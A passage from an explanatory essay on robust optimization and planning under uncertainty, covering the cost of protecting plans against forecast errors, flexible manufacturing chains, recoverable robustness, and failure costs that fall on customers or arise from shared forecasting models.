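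Defenders answer that this is a reason to choose a better set. In the same test, sets built around the forecasts produced plans worth between 1,291 and 1,311 on average, compared with 1,311 for a plan that treated the forecasts as exact. Protection lowered the average value by at most 1.5 percent, similar to the small losses on most NETLIB problems.

*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a study of military logistics, found a similar pattern. Improving robustness to an adversary by 18 percent required giving up 10.7 percent of the nominal plan's quality, but most of that improvement required giving up less than 3 percent. Very small uncertainty sets didn't improve robustness at all because they didn't change the ranking of the options. A planner who tries only a little protection may wrongly conclude that protection is useless.

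Zhao and colleagues also report a case in which robust planning saved money. They planned a week of orders for products from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong Maicai, using demand forecasts from a neural network. At 90 percent coverage, the best robust plan cost 7.74 percent less than the plan that treated the forecasts as exact. But they had multiplied the real demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by about 10 percent on average and so favoured plans with extra stock. The saving may be smaller when demand is as likely to fall as to rise.

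Protection is not always so cheap. On PILOT4, full protection against errors of 2 percent cost about 7 percent.

The other main objection is that robust methods move the guesswork rather than remove it. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In 2021, a government-appointed expert panel in Great Britain raised a similar concern about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people implicitly assume probabilities. For instance, a manager who cares whether a plan tolerates errors of 20 units presumably thinks larger errors are less likely.

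This objection seems right, but it also applies to nominal planning, where the planner implicitly guesses that the errors are zero. Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for planners who know something about the probabilities but can't state them exactly. The planner specifies, say, that a cold winter is less likely than a normal one, and then chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case average cost over all probabilities that fit this ordering. The planner then no longer chooses as though an extreme scenario were certain.

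### Flexibility instead of spare capacity

A company can also protect itself by making its plans easier to change. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, Jordan and Graves (1991) studied car factories, where managers decide one to three years in advance which plant can build which model. Demand forecasts made that early had been off by about 40 percent on average.

Their simplest example has two car models and two plants that can each build 100 cars. Demand for each model is independently 50, 100 or 150, with equal probability. If each plant builds only its own model, expected sales are 167 cars. If both plants can build both models, expected sales rise to 178, because a plant can build the other model when demand for its own is low. Adding capacity for roughly 15 more cars at each plant instead would give about the same sales, but the plants would use 77 percent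 of their capacity rather than 89 percent.

Full flexibility would be expensive with ten plants and ten models, because every plant would need the equipment for nine additional models. Jordan and Graves found that adding just one model per plant works nearly as well if the assignments form a closed chain. Plant 2 can also build plant 1's model, plant 3 can also build plant 2's, and so on through plant 10, and plant 1 can also build plant 10's.

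| Arrangement | Additional assignments | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one model | 0 | 853 |
| Five separate pairs of plants | 10 | about 900 |
| One closed chain | 10 | about 950 |
| Every plant builds every model | 90 | 954 |

The figure for pairs is an estimate based on the same demand assumptions. Pairs need as many extra assignments as the chain but provide less than half the benefit, because a pair with too much demand can't use idle capacity elsewhere. In the chain, plant 3 can take over some of plant 2's work, which frees plant 2 to help plant 1. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare report that pairs also did much worse than full flexibility in supply chains with several stages, while chains did well.

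Flexibility lets a company shift capacity between products but doesn't add any. In the two-plant example, if demand for both models always rose and fell together, expected sales would stay at 167 however flexible the plants were. Jordan and Graves leave out the cost of the additional equipment, which a company would have to compare with the extra sales.

Recoverable robustness applies this idea to plans that allow limited repairs. The planner looks for the cheapest plan such that, for every parameter value in the uncertainty set, some permitted repair makes the plan feasible. Unlike general recourse, recoverable robustness restricts the repairs in advance, for example to swapping at most five crews or adding at most three hours of work.

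The depot with 100 trips reserved 182 spare minutes of driving time. If it could call in a relief driver for up to 167 minutes at three times the normal rate, and trip errors are spread evenly between −6 and 6 minutes, it should reserve only 15 minutes. It would need the relief driver for about 8 minutes a day on average, so the total cost would equal about 38 minutes of normal driving instead of 182. The arrangement saves money as long as keeping the driver on call costs less than the 144-minute difference.

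The repair has to be available when the depot needs it. A relief driver shared with nine other depots may already be busy during a storm. Southwest's schedulers couldn't reassign crews fast enough once thousands of flights were affected.

### Costs that fall on other people

These calculations assume that whoever chooses the plan also pays for its failure. Suppose an overload in the knapsack problem costs 5,592 in total, but the operator pays only 500 and its customers pay the rest. The operator will choose a Γ of 25.5, although 48.1 would minimize the combined cost. If the overload probabilities equal their bounds, choosing 25.5 instead of 48.1 saves the operator about 29 on average and costs the customers about 211.

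The British electricity calculation avoids this by including customers' losses. The £17,000 is the value of a megawatt-hour to the people who go without it, not the revenue a power company loses. A company that had to pay only a tenth of that value would have no financial reason to add capacity once the expected shortage fell to 28.8 hours a year.

Penalties and compensation can have the same effect as including those losses directly, if they are large enough. Southwest bore much of the cost of its collapse, which gave it a strong reason to invest in recovery. But its own losses don't measure the stranded passengers' lost time and missed holidays.

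Shared models create a risk that no single company has a reason to account for. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of running short on a given day, and emergency suppliers can help two of them at a time. If the shortages are independent, three or more run short on the same day about once in 8,800 days. If all ten use the same forecasting model and its errors cause the shortages, all ten run short about once in 100 days.

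In both cases, each company's own records show a shortage on 1 percent of days. A company deciding how much stock to hold would therefore see no reason to buy more protection, even though the emergency supplies it relies on would run out far more often. It could find the problem by asking its suppliers who else depends on them and which forecasts those customers use. Using a different model would help only if the models make different mistakes, and two models trained on the same sales data may not.
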